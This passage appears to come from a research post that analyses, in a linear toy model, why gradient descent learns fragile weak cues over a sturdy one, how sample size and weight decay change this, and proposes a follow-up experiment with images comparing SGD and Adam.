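Gradient descent changes the weights on all 100 weak cues at once, so together these cues soon outweigh the sturdy one. After the first step on 100 examples, the classifier is about 99.9% accurate on new data but less than 1% accurate under attack. More training doesn't fix this, because the rule with the largest margin on such a small sample also relies on the weak cues.

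With a million examples, no combination of weak clues fits them all, and the rule with the largest margin uses only the sturdy cue. Gradient descent eventually approaches that rule, but a rough calculation suggests that the network would need billions of steps to become even moderately robust. A researcher who stopped much sooner would see a fragile network and might wrongly conclude that more data doesn't help.

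So in this linear version, the too-smart account is right when the sturdy cue is imperfect, and the too-dumb account is right when it is perfect. If weight decay were added, the objective would be at fault, because both learners would have the same single best solution, and that solution would rely on the weak clues unless the penalty was extremely small.

The next step would be to replace the linear classifier with a neural network and present the cues as images, with a large shape as the sturdy cue and a faint pixel pattern in place of the weak clues. The experiment could then compare SGD and Adam, using the same architecture and loss. Researchers would first need to construct weights that implement the robust rule in that architecture. Otherwise, a fragile result could mean that the network was unable to represent the rule.
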